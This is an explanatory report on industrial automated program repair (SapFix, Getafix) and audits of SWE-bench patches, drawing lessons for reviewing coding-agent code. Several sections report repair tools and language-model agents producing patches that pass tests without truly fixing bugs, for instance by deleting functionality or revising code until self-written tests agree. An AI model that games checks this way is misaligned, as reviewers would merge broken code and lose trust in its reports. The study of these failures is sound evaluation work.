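# Lessons from industrial automated program repair for deploying coding agents

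## What automated program repair is and how a patch reaches production

Automated program repair (APR) is software that generates code changes meant to fix known bugs. Academic groups have worked on it for well over a decade, and since 2018 large companies have shown machine-written patches to their own developers. This has left a record of which patches developers accepted, which they rejected, and what was wrong with some of the patches that passed every test. That record can now help people decide how closely to check code written by coding agents. These are language models that read files, run tools and edit code in a loop until they judge the task done, and they write most of the new code at some leading AI companies. Program repair is an older, smaller case of the same problem, because reviewers can't be sure a change is right just because it passes its tests.

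### From bug to merged change

A large company typically keeps its source code in a shared codebase that many engineers change every day. They find bugs in several ways. Users' phones send crash reports, or a test fails. A static analyser, which checks code for likely bugs without running it, may flag a suspicious line. Some companies also run automated testers that work through an app's screens until something crashes.

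An engineer then has to locate the fault. A program often crashes at a line other than the faulty one, so the engineer works back through the calls that led to the crash or checks recent changes to that part of the code. The engineer then edits a private copy of the code to produce a patch, a proposed change to source code. Meta calls a change submitted for review a diff, and GitHub, a code-hosting site, calls it a pull request.

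The patch must pass a merge gate, the set of conditions a change must meet before it joins the shared codebase. Typically the code must compile, the tests must pass, and someone other than the author must read and approve the change. A patch that meets these conditions lands, or merges, and reaches users in a later release.

Repair software starts work after another tool or a person has found a bug. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey, divides the repair process into locating the fault, gathering the surrounding code the generator needs, generating a patch, and validating it by compiling it and running tests or further analyses. A reviewer then examines the patch, much as they would a colleague's. Facebook's tool SapFix followed this process. It drafted and tested fixes, and an engineer had to approve each one before it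 landed in the codebase.

In the testing step, a reproduction test that fails on the buggy program should pass on the repaired one, and regression tests check that whatever worked before still works. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting the two results separately, because a patch can fix the reported symptom but break adjacent behavior.

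### Ways of generating a patch

The classic repair method is search by mutation. GenProg, an early academic system, makes small edits to a program, such as deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere in the same code, and uses test results to guide the search from one variant to the next. Later auditors re-ran its archived patches and found many of them wrong. *Program Repair*, a survey by Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022), describes constraint-based repair alongside search. A constraint-based system uses the tests to work out what condition the new code must satisfy, then looks for an expression that satisfies it.

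Fix templates limit the edits a repair system has to consider. A template is a ready-made edit with gaps to fill, such as "before using X, check that X exists", and the system tries it wherever it fits. Other systems, such as Getafix, also from Facebook, learn their patterns from the edits engineers made to fix earlier bugs. They group similar edits and generalise each group into a rule.

Language models write the patch directly, with no fixed list of edits. Some systems keep the model inside a set sequence of steps. Agentless, for example, takes it through locating, repairing and validating in that order. In SWE-agent, the model chooses when to open a file, edit it or run a test. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) sorts 66 systems partly by what controls the loop. A reviewer knows what to look for in a patch from a null-check template, because the template can produce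 only null checks. A model can produce almost any change, so it can fix more bugs but, as the 2026 survey notes, can also produce more patches that look right but are wrong.

### A patch that passes and is wrong

Take an invented shop whose program settles invoices with this Java function:

```java
void settle(Invoice invoice) {
    Card card = invoice.customer().savedCard();
    gateway.charge(card.number(), invoice.total());
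    invoice.markSettled();
}
```

Some customers pay by bank debit and have no saved card. For them `savedCard()` returns null, the programmer's term for "nothing there", and the program crashes on the next line when it tries to read a card number. A repair system receives the crash and proposes a null check:

```java
void settle(Invoice invoice) {
    Card card = invoice.customer().savedCard();
    if (card != null) {
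        gateway.charge(card.number(), invoice.total());
    }
    invoice.markSettled();
}
```

The reproduction test looks like this:

```java
@Test
void settlesInvoiceForCustomerWithoutCard() {
    Invoice invoice = invoiceFor(bankDebitCustomer(), 40);
    settle(invoice);
    assertTrue(invoice.isSettled());
}
```

The test crashed on the old code but passes on the patched code. An older regression test, in which a customer pays 40 euros by card, also passes. But the shop never gets the bank-debit customer's money, because the new function skips the payment, marks the invoice as settled and reports nothing. This is arguably worse than the crash, which left the invoice open and gave an engineer a reason to investigate. The right fix would have debited the customer's bank account.

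The null check is a *plausible* patch, meaning that it passes all the tests used to check it. It is not a *correct* patch, which would make the software behave as intended even in cases the tests don't cover. A patch that is plausible but not correct is called an *overfitting* patch. Overfitting in this sense doesn't depend on whether a model saw the answer during training, so a system can overfit the tests even on a bug nobody has seen before.

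A patch is plausible only relative to a particular set of tests. If the test above also checked that the gateway received 40 euros, the same patch would fail. The original test ran the changed code but didn't check the money, so a tool that measures which lines the tests reach would have reported no problem. *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2024) calls a test suite an incomplete specification because it describes only part of what a program can do. People overfit to tests too, as Wu and colleagues note, citing an experiment that found overfitting in patches by novice programmers. But a programmer who adds a null check usually has some idea what the function is for, while a search that stops at the first patch to pass is guided only by the tests.

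The *oracle* is whatever decides that a behaviour is right. It may be a test, a static analyser, a reference fix (the patch that the project's developers eventually wrote) or a person. In the example, the oracle was `assertTrue(invoice.isSettled())`, a poor proxy for whether the shop got paid. A reference fix is a stricter oracle, but it can reject correct patches, since there is often more than one good way to fix a bug. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, 45 of the 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developers' fixes, so an oracle that required identical code would have rejected them.

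### What an acceptance rate is a share of

Companies mostly report the acceptance rate instead, which is the share of patches that developers accept. To interpret it, readers need to know which patches were counted in the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system generates 200 patches in a month. Tests and other filters discard 120, so developers see 80. They accept 30, reject 20, and never open the other 30. The acceptance rate is 15% of patches generated, 37.5% of patches shown, or 60% of patches reviewed.

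All three figures are true, and they suit different purposes. An engineer can use the share of generated patches that are accepted to see how much computing goes into each usable fix. The share of shown patches that are accepted is more useful to a manager worried about developers' time, because it counts the patches that people ignored. The share of reviewed patches that are accepted leaves those out, so it makes a tool look better than it is if developers never open its worst suggestions. Abstention, a system's decision not to attempt a bug it is unlikely to fix, can raise all three figures without improving any patch. None of them measures correctness, since a reviewer in a hurry might well accept the null check.

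### How a general coding agent differs

A language-model repair system and a general coding agent may run on the same model, but they differ in the tasks people give them and in what people let them access or change.

| | Repair system | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One known bug, often of a single kind, such as a crash on a null value | Whatever someone describes in words: a feature, a migration, an investigation, or a bug |
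| Size of change | Usually a few lines in one place | From one line to many files |
| Source of the oracle | Usually tests or an analyser that existed before the patch, then a reviewer | Often tests that the agent writes during the task, then a reviewer |
| Power to act | Proposes a patch | Runs commands, calls tools, starts other agents; can merge or deploy if its permissions allow |

A request for new behaviour seldom comes with a test to serve as the oracle, so the agent writes one. Repair agents already do this. Agentless generates reproduction tests to choose among its candidate fixes, and SWE-agent can write and run reproduction code as it works. Wu and colleagues point out that such tests may be based on the same misreading as the patch. For example, an agent that took the shop's bug report to mean "stop the crash" could write both the null check and the test above, and the null check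 would pass. Once an agent has used a test's results to revise its code, passing that test is also no longer independent evidence that the code is right.

Giving agents wider powers creates a different problem, because a merge gate examines only the final change and doesn't protect against harmful commands an agent runs before then. *How agents are transforming work* (2026), from OpenAI, describes agents that work independently for minutes or hours, calling tools and interacting with their environment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer set the company's model, Claude, to work on the live incident, giving it some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two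 hours. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days. Most of Claude's work happened before there was a patch to review.

### What coding agents can do in late 2026

Getting a patch to pass the tests is now the easy part of fixing a reported bug. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, gives a model a codebase and a bug report from a real project and checks its patch against the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, models' scores rose from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. However, the scores count plausible patches, meaning those that pass the tests, and some of these patches may overfit the tests without correctly fixing the bug.

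Agents also take on much longer jobs. The evaluation organisation METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. According to Anthropic, METR had found by mid-2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure. METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is fast and getting harder to measure. Results are weaker on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

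Agents succeed less often on everyday work inside a company than on benchmarks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays OpenAI's own estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, however, so researchers may have got better at choosing what to delegate. Performance is also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the failure rate on complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models, at about 75%.

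Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put its own share at 75% of new code in April 2026, with engineers approving the AI-generated code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that such percentages depend on which code is counted, for example whether they include scripts that somebody runs once and throws away. It also warns that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a gain in engineers' speed.

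In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code and not their quality, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines. In April alone, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer overseeing the work thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

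## Audits of patches that pass their tests

Reviewers who face more machine-written code than they can read need to know how often a patch that passes its tests is still wrong. Researchers have measured this since at least 2015 by taking patches that passed and checking them again, either by running more tests, comparing them with the developers' own fixes, or asking a person to judge them. Almost all the patches from the early search-based tools were wrong. For coding agents of 2024 and 2025, estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from about one in ten to one in five, and much of that spread comes from how the auditors decided whether a patch was correct.

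### Early repair tools

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches that GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, had reported for bugs in real C programs. All three systems are supposed to keep only patches that give the right output on every test. Most of the reported patches did not, and were accepted because of errors in the software that ran the tests.

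Wu and colleagues describe two of these faults. Some test scripts checked only a weak stand-in for the program's output. For example, a script might confirm that the program exited normally but never open the file it wrote. In the tests for the PHP programming language, the patched interpreter helped judge its own results, so a patch that damaged the interpreter could also damage the check. Faults like these still occur. Wu and colleagues report that UTBoost, a later audit, changed the verdict on 79 patches just by repairing the code that reads the test logs. Those patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for quality.

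The patches that actually passed were mostly wrong as well. Qi and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority were equivalent to a single edit that deletes functionality. Deletion works surprisingly well against a thin test suite because a failure caused by a faulty feature goes away when the feature stops running. The regression tests reveal the loss only if one of them checks that the feature still works. The null check in the shop example deletes functionality in this sense.

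Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a repair tool that only removes functionality. They report that it produced at least as many correct patches as the three earlier systems, and at least as many that passed the tests. Fan Long, a co-author, later said that they had meant the paper to introduce a new repair algorithm, but turned it into a study of plausibility and correctness in response to reviewers' comments.

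Results on Java bugs were not much better. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites an earlier team that judged 84 plausible patches by hand and found only 11 correct. Wu and colleagues describe an analysis of two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong plausible patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a tool stopped at an early plausible patch, a larger search space led to fewer correct repairs, because the tool reached more wrong patches first. The exact ratios are specific to those tools, but a language model that samples many candidate patches and keeps one that passes runs the same risk.

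Some of the trouble comes from using the same tests to build a patch and to judge it. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) let repair tools work with one set of tests on small student programs, then ran the patched programs on an independent set. They found that when a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them.

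The same experiment found overfitting in novices' patches, and the tools did no worse than the novices. Better tests during repair led to better results on the independent tests, but trimming each patch to its smallest form didn't remove the overfitting. The programs were small, so the effects may differ in size in a company's codebase. The novices' results suggest that a patch's behavior needs checking even when a person wrote it.

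### Coding agents on SWE-bench

An agent working on a SWE-bench task never sees the tests that will grade it, so it can't search for a patch that satisfies them as GenProg did. Its patch can still pass and be wrong, because the project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix and had no reason to anticipate the mistakes in someone else's. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) lists Agentless and Google's internal repair agent, Passerine, among the newer systems that produce overfitting patches.

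Wang and colleagues audited 877 plausible patches that three leading systems of the time, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, had produced for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so Wang and colleagues first ran all the others too and found that 68 patches (7.8%) had broken something. In one task, the agent had to make Django, a web framework, write session data in an older format. Its encoder passed the benchmark's tests, but Django's existing decoder couldn't read the output, and a test in another file failed. A company that runs its full test suite before merging would probably catch errors like this.

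For the second check, the team built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences in behavior between the agent's patch and the developers' fix. It picks out functions that the project's tests already call and that lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model both patches and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times on both versions to filter out tests that fail at random. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and the full set of developer tests had missed 215 of those.

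One of them concerned SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy raised an error when creating a point with real coordinates, wrongly reporting that they were imaginary. CodeStory's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but it also let SymPy accept points whose coordinates were imaginary. The developers had instead corrected the check. The GenProg audit ten years earlier had also found patches that passed their tests by disabling something.

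A patch that differs from the developers' fix can still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Of the incorrect patches, 11 did what the bug report asked but broke something else, 6 fixed only some of the cases, 3 made irrelevant changes, and 2 contained coding errors. In 8 of the 22, the fault was in an extra change that the developers' fix didn't make. A reviewer can look for such changes without a reference fix by asking how each edit relates to the bug.

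For most of the uncertain patches, correctness depended on details that the bug report didn't specify. In one case, users of the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't save certain figures to a file. The agent's patch let them save, but a reloaded figure no longer had its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The developers' fix kept the canvas available, but nobody had written down whether a reloaded figure should have one.

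Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that 11.0% of the plausible patches were incorrect, and that this inflated the systems' scores by 6.2 percentage points (according to the paper's abstract) or 6.4 (according to its body). These estimates count every uncertain patch as acceptable. If all 51 uncertain patches were wrong, the same calculation would give an incorrect share of about 31%.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

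In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how often patches that pass a test written by the same language model also pass the benchmark's hidden tests. For each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they took one patch from Agentless and one test from the test generator e-Otter++, both using the same model.

When a patch failed its generated test, the model used the test and the error logs to revise the patch, the test or both, for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests.

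| Model | Passed at the first attempt | Passed only after refinement | All passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

The loop did not change patches that had passed at the first attempt. The overall share of wrong patches rose because most of the newly passing ones were wrong. With Claude, nearly four in five of the patches that passed at the first attempt were correct, compared with 8 of the 22 that passed only after revision. The net gain was five correct patches, because one of the eight had been correct before the loop started and the loop broke two others that had been correct.

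A Django task shows how a revised patch can go wrong. The bug report said that Django's admin pages displayed JSON data with single quotation marks instead of the double ones JSON requires, and it gave one example, which the generated test checked. The first patch failed, so the model rewrote it to convert the value to JSON and, if the conversion failed, to show the placeholder for an empty field. The new patch passed, but the hidden test included a value that can't be converted to JSON, which Django should display unchanged. The new patch would show the placeholder instead, making the field look empty.

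The generated test couldn't expose this mistake because, as in the shop example, the test and the patch came from the same reading of the same report and had the same gap. Repeated revision makes the two agree but adds no information about what the project needs. The models also seldom changed the test. Claude changed only the code in 18 of its 22 successful revisions.

Using a second model to write the tests may help less than hoped, since Wu and colleagues point out that different models can share training sources and interpretations. They also distinguish tests fixed before the patch existed, which are free of its influence, from tests that someone revised after seeing the patch.

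Bad tests cause some of the disagreement in the table. Ahmed and colleagues didn't try to separate bad tests from bad patches. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) reports that, on 63.0% of these tasks, e-Otter++ with Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a test that failed before the reference fix and passed after it. On the rest, its test did not distinguish the buggy program from the repaired one.

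A test that distinguishes the buggy program from the reference fix may still give wrong results on other patches. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs generated tests on many candidate patches per task. The best configuration's tests distinguished the buggy program from the reference fix on 59% of tasks. They did this and also classified every candidate patch correctly on only 9% of tasks, with the benchmark's official tests as the standard.

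Ahmed and colleagues also hid the generated test from the model and told it only that its patch had failed. Fewer patches then went on to pass the test, but 8 of Claude's 14 were still wrong. Showing the model the developers' own tests for the fix worked much better. Of the patches that passed those tests, 5.8% with Claude and 11.3% with GPT-4o broke regression tests. A team that writes its tests before asking for a patch would be in roughly this position, but it probably wouldn't get many more fixes, since the number of tasks Claude solved rose only from 229 to 243.

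Changed lines that the generated test doesn't run may also be an easily checked warning sign of overfitting. Among Claude's patches that passed both sets of tests, the generated test typically ran every changed line, while for the overfitting patches the median share was below 80%. A reviewer could look more closely at patches with lines the test didn't run, although the averages for the two groups were much closer, at 95% and 90%.

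### Tests that reject good patches

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to patches from the top 30 systems on its leaderboard at the end of 2025. A language model first wrote tests for relevant lines that the existing tests never reached. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and tests to catch them. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

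The deliberately wrong patches contributed most of the improvement over the model's first batch of tests. That batch caught at least one bad patch on 190 tasks. Covering more lines of code raised the number to 198, and adding the tests built from wrong patches raised it to 251.

Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests they had added and found that, on 53 of the 500 tasks, these tests required a detail specific to the reference fix. They corrected those tests before reporting their main result. Excluding those tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15%.

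Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. On one Django task, 25 patches passed a database password to another program without converting it to text. They fail the new test, which supplies a password that isn't text, such as a number. The developers' fix included the conversion, but a maintainer might reasonably doubt that the case matters.

Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They had no category for uncertain cases, whereas Wang and colleagues classified two-thirds of theirs as uncertain. The 19.8% is therefore probably closer to the share of patches a demanding reviewer would question than to the share that are definitely wrong.

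OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the opposite error, good patches that fail their tests. It covers 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 didn't solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. On 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task on the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. On another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description didn't specify. For instance, the tests for one SymPy task cover three bugs, although its description mentions only one.

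OpenAI picked tasks that its model kept failing, so the 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It does imply that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, have serious flaws.

Models can sometimes pass such tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that wasn't explicitly specified in the task description, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. A system that solves a task like this independently can fail because it doesn't remember the original fix.

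OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It has since withdrawn that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks (34.1%) broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 (27.4%). Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered such weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Yu and colleagues had found a similar weakness in a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, where their stricter tests lowered the average score by 16.5 percentage points.

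### What maintainers would merge

The maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts look at more than whether the tests pass. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 agent patches much as they would review ordinary contributions, without being told which patches came from an AI. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The adjustment matters because they also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes they reviewed, all of which their projects had merged.

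Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human contributor can usually revise and resubmit. So half of the patches weren't ready to merge as submitted, but fewer than half were functionally wrong. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may well do better.

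### From benchmarks to a company's merge gate

These figures don't measure the share of wrong patches that land in a company's codebase. Most of the audits count a patch as a success once it passes the tests, but in a company it usually has to pass a wider set of tests and then satisfy a reviewer. The wider tests would probably catch many of the 68 patches that failed in the first part of Wang and colleagues' audit. A benchmark can't show how many of the others a reviewer would catch, because that depends on how well the reviewer knows the code and how much time they have.

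The tests differ too. SWE-bench draws on 12 well-maintained open-source Python projects. A company's tests may be more thorough than those projects' tests for a payment system and almost absent for an internal tool. Models are also less likely to have seen private code in training, which removes an advantage they have on public benchmarks. These differences could make wrong patches more or less common than in the audits, so a company would have to measure its own rate.

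The company couldn't run PatchDiff on incoming patches, though, because, as Wu and colleagues note, a bug that nobody has fixed yet has no reference fix to compare against. It could instead give its agents old bugs that its engineers have already fixed and compare the agents' patches with the engineers', which would at least show how much its own tests miss.

Reviewers in a company have one advantage over the auditors: the person who reported the bug is often a colleague, so they can ask what the software should do. Wang and colleagues had to leave 51 of their 77 patches undecided because the bug reports didn't specify the behaviour in question.

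## Pattern-based repair at Facebook: SapFix and Getafix

Facebook, now Meta, was among the first companies to record what its own engineers did with machine-written patches. The records begin in 2018 and cover two tools. SapFix repaired crashes in the company's Android apps. Getafix suggested fixes for static analyser warnings and supplied SapFix with fix templates. Neither used a language model, although Meta has since built a repair agent that does. The tools' builders, several of whom worked on both, also ran the trials and wrote them up, so nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

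### From a crash to a proposed fix

SapFix began with crashes found by Sapienz, Facebook's automated app tester. Sapienz sent engineers the list of calls that led to each crash and a video of the crash that they could step through. According to *Deploying Search Based Software Engineering with Sapienz at Facebook*, engineers fixed at least about 75% of the crashes Sapienz reported. They evidently thought most of these crashes were worth fixing, so when they didn't use a SapFix patch, they probably had a reason other than the crash being unimportant.

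Sapienz and Facebook's static analyser, Infer, narrowed each crash down to a piece of code. If the crash happened very often, SapFix reverted all or part of the change that had introduced it. For other crashes, it first tried templates drawn from engineers' earlier fixes. If no template fitted, it mutated the crashing statement until it found a potential fix.

SapFix usually generated several candidate patches per crash and tested each on its own build of the app. It checked whether the patched code compiled, whether the crash still happened, and whether any new crashes appeared. For the last two checks, it used tests written by Facebook's developers and tests from Sapienz.

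SapFix then sent one of the surviving patches to the engineer whose change had caused the crash (Marginean, Bader and colleagues, *SapFix*, 2019). That engineer was a sensible reviewer because they had worked on the code recently and probably knew what it was for. If the engineer accepted the patch, SapFix landed it and discarded the other candidates. If the engineer rejected it, or nobody reviewed it within seven days, SapFix abandoned it. The time limit kept old patches from piling up, but some of the abandoned patches may have been good.

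### Why SapFix handled only null-pointer crashes

Gao and colleagues note that SapFix worked only on null dereferences. Such crashes, like the one in the shop example, suited a first deployment partly because they are common. In *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry*, Beller, Wong and colleagues (2020) later analysed more than 18,000 fixes for crashes in Facebook's mobile code and found that the most common kind of fix was adding a null check.

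The usual repairs are also short. An engineer can skip the call that needs the missing value, return from the function early, or supply a default. A tool can quickly try all of these near the line that crashed. Choosing the right one is much harder because it depends on why the value was missing. For instance, SapFix could not have determined from the shop's crash report that the customer paid by bank debit.

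### What happened to the patches

Over three months in 2018, SapFix generated 165 patches for 57 crashes, and 131 of the patches (79%) passed all the tests. SapFix sent engineers only one patch per crash, so it reported 55 in total.

Engineers landed 14 patches as they were. Marginean and colleagues count another 13 as correct, 14 as wrong and 16 as having no verdict. These four groups add up to 57 crashes, so the last group presumably includes the two crashes for which SapFix reported nothing. The same results give three quite different success rates:

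| What counts as a success | Out of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch landed unchanged | All crashes | 14 of 57 | 25% |
| The patch landed or was otherwise correct | All crashes | 27 of 57 | 47% |
| The patch landed or was otherwise correct | Crashes with a verdict | 27 of 41 | 66% |

The 25% is how often SapFix spared an engineer from writing a fix. The other two rates are estimates of correctness, and they differ only in how they treat the 16 crashes without a verdict. The rate is 47% if all 16 are counted as failures and 66% if they are left out, which is fair only if those patches were about as good as the rest.

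The pilot was also small. If the 57 crashes were a random sample of the null-pointer crashes SapFix might have to repair, the 95% confidence interval around the 25% would run from about 15% to 37%. A company deciding whether to build a similar tool could not tell from this pilot whether to expect a usable patch for one crash in seven or one in three.

### Wrong patches that passed the tests

Of the 41 patches with a verdict, 14 (34%) were wrong even though they had passed the tests. Some added a null check to a value that could never be null. If the value really was never null, the check can't have stopped the crash. The crash may have happened only on some runs and not recurred when SapFix tested the patch. An unnecessary check may be harmless at runtime, but it leaves the real fault in place and suggests to later readers of the code that the value can be null.

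Another patch may have hidden a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Suppose one part of an app loads a user's profile while another part displays it. If the display code runs first, it finds no profile and crashes. A null check would prevent the crash, but the user would see an empty page whenever this happened, and engineers would get no crash report to investigate, as in the shop example.

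In another case, the developers wanted to keep the crash. Programmers sometimes make an app crash deliberately when it reaches a state that should be impossible, because continuing could corrupt data or make the original bug harder to find. SapFix's oracle was the absence of a crash, so any patch that removed a deliberate crash counted as a success. Only a reviewer who knew why the crash was there could catch such a patch.

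Facebook's tests were also poor at catching missing null checks. Beller and colleagues used Getafix in reverse to plant bugs in recently changed code and see whether the company's tests would catch them. The tests caught 34.9% of the 808 changes that removed null checks, and they missed more than half of all 15,493 planted bugs.

Removing some of those null checks may have been harmless because they were unnecessary. But Beller and colleagues showed each of 26 developers a planted bug that tests had missed in code the developer had recently changed, and 22 agreed that it exposed a lack of testing. If tests usually miss the removal of a null check, they will probably also miss many wrong checks that a repair tool adds.

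### Reversions and old crashes

Engineers declined all 18 reversions that SapFix proposed. From a tester's point of view, a reversion is one of the safer repairs, because it returns the code to a state in which the crash didn't occur. But it also removes what the engineer was trying to add, and SapFix sent the proposal to that same engineer, who had good reason to repair the new code instead if they still wanted the feature. Many patches from the early academic tools also passed by deleting functionality, but they never needed approval from the person who wrote the deleted code.

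SapFix's developers also tried it on old crashes. In three days they showed engineers 195 patches, of which 29 (15%) landed. They then ended the trial to avoid spamming engineers.

The trial landed twice as many fixes in three days as the main pilot had in three months. But it also sent engineers 166 patches that didn't land, or about 55 a day, compared with about three a week in the main pilot. Engineers have to open each of these patches or learn to ignore them, and those who get used to ignoring a tool's patches will miss the good ones too.

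The age of the crashes may have contributed to the low acceptance rate. An engineer who gets a patch for last year's code has to relearn what the code does. Facebook had seen a similar effect with static analysis warnings. In one case, engineers fixed about 70% of the warnings that appeared while they were submitting a change, but none of those they received as a separate list.

### How Getafix learns its patterns

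Getafix avoids one of SapFix's problems by suggesting fixes while engineers are still working on the code. When Infer warns that a value might be null, Getafix looks for a fix similar to ones engineers have made before. *Getafix* (Bader, Scott and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tool finds patterns in these earlier fixes without anyone writing them by hand.

Getafix starts with pairs of files from before and after an engineer fixed a warning. It converts each file into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code, and compares the two trees to find the individual edits. This can show that an engineer moved a function and added a line inside it, whereas a line-by-line comparison would show the whole function as deleted and rewritten.

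It then merges similar edits into patterns. Suppose that engineers made these two fixes, each of which uses zero if an object is missing:

```java
photo.getWidth()   →   photo != null ? photo.getWidth() : 0
names.size()       →   names != null ? names.size() : 0
```

The edits differ only in the name of the object and the function called on it. Getafix replaces those parts with gaps, here called A and B, and keeps everything else:

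```java
A.B()   →   A != null ? A.B() : 0
```

Getafix repeats this step, each time merging the two edits or patterns that lose the least detail when combined. This produces a tree with engineers' edits at the bottom and increasingly general patterns above them. Edits unrelated to the warning tend to drop out because they rarely resemble one another closely enough to form a pattern.

Getafix keeps specific patterns as well as general ones, because a very general pattern fits in too many places. "If A is null, return early" could go before or after almost any line. A more specific version adds the early return just before a method call on A, so it shows where the new line belongs. Getafix also records which variable Infer's warning was about, so that it can replace A with the right name.

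### How Getafix chooses one fix

Several patterns usually fit the same warning, and Getafix has to choose quickly. It can't run the test suite on each candidate, as SapFix does, partly because the engineer may not have finished the code. Instead, it gives each candidate a score by multiplying three numbers:

- **Prevalence** is the share of past fixes that used the pattern.
- **Location** is the share of those fixes that engineers made at the same distance from the warning.
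- **Specialisation** is higher for patterns that fit fewer places. A pattern that fits one in every 200 pieces of the syntax tree scores 200.

Bader and colleagues illustrate this with a function that clears a list on the screen and might crash if the list is missing. They assume the following values for three possible fixes:

| Possible fix | Prevalence | Location | Specialisation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
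| Return early if the list is missing, with no surrounding code in the pattern | 0.03 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Add a null check to the expression that makes the call | 0.05 | 0.95 | 40 | 1.9 |
| Return early just before a call on the list | 0.02 | 0.9 | 200 | 3.6 |

The third pattern scores highest, even though engineers have used it least often, because it closely matches the code. The score estimates how likely an engineer is to write a given fix. Past fixes are a reasonable guide to that likelihood, but a fix that suited similar code before can still be wrong for this code.

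Getafix then applies the top-ranked fix and runs Infer again. If the warning disappears, as it does in 84% of cases, Getafix shows the fix to the engineer. Otherwise it shows nothing. It could try the second-ranked fix, but that would mean another run of Infer and a longer wait. Predicting a fix takes between 2 and 9 seconds on average, depending on the type of warning.

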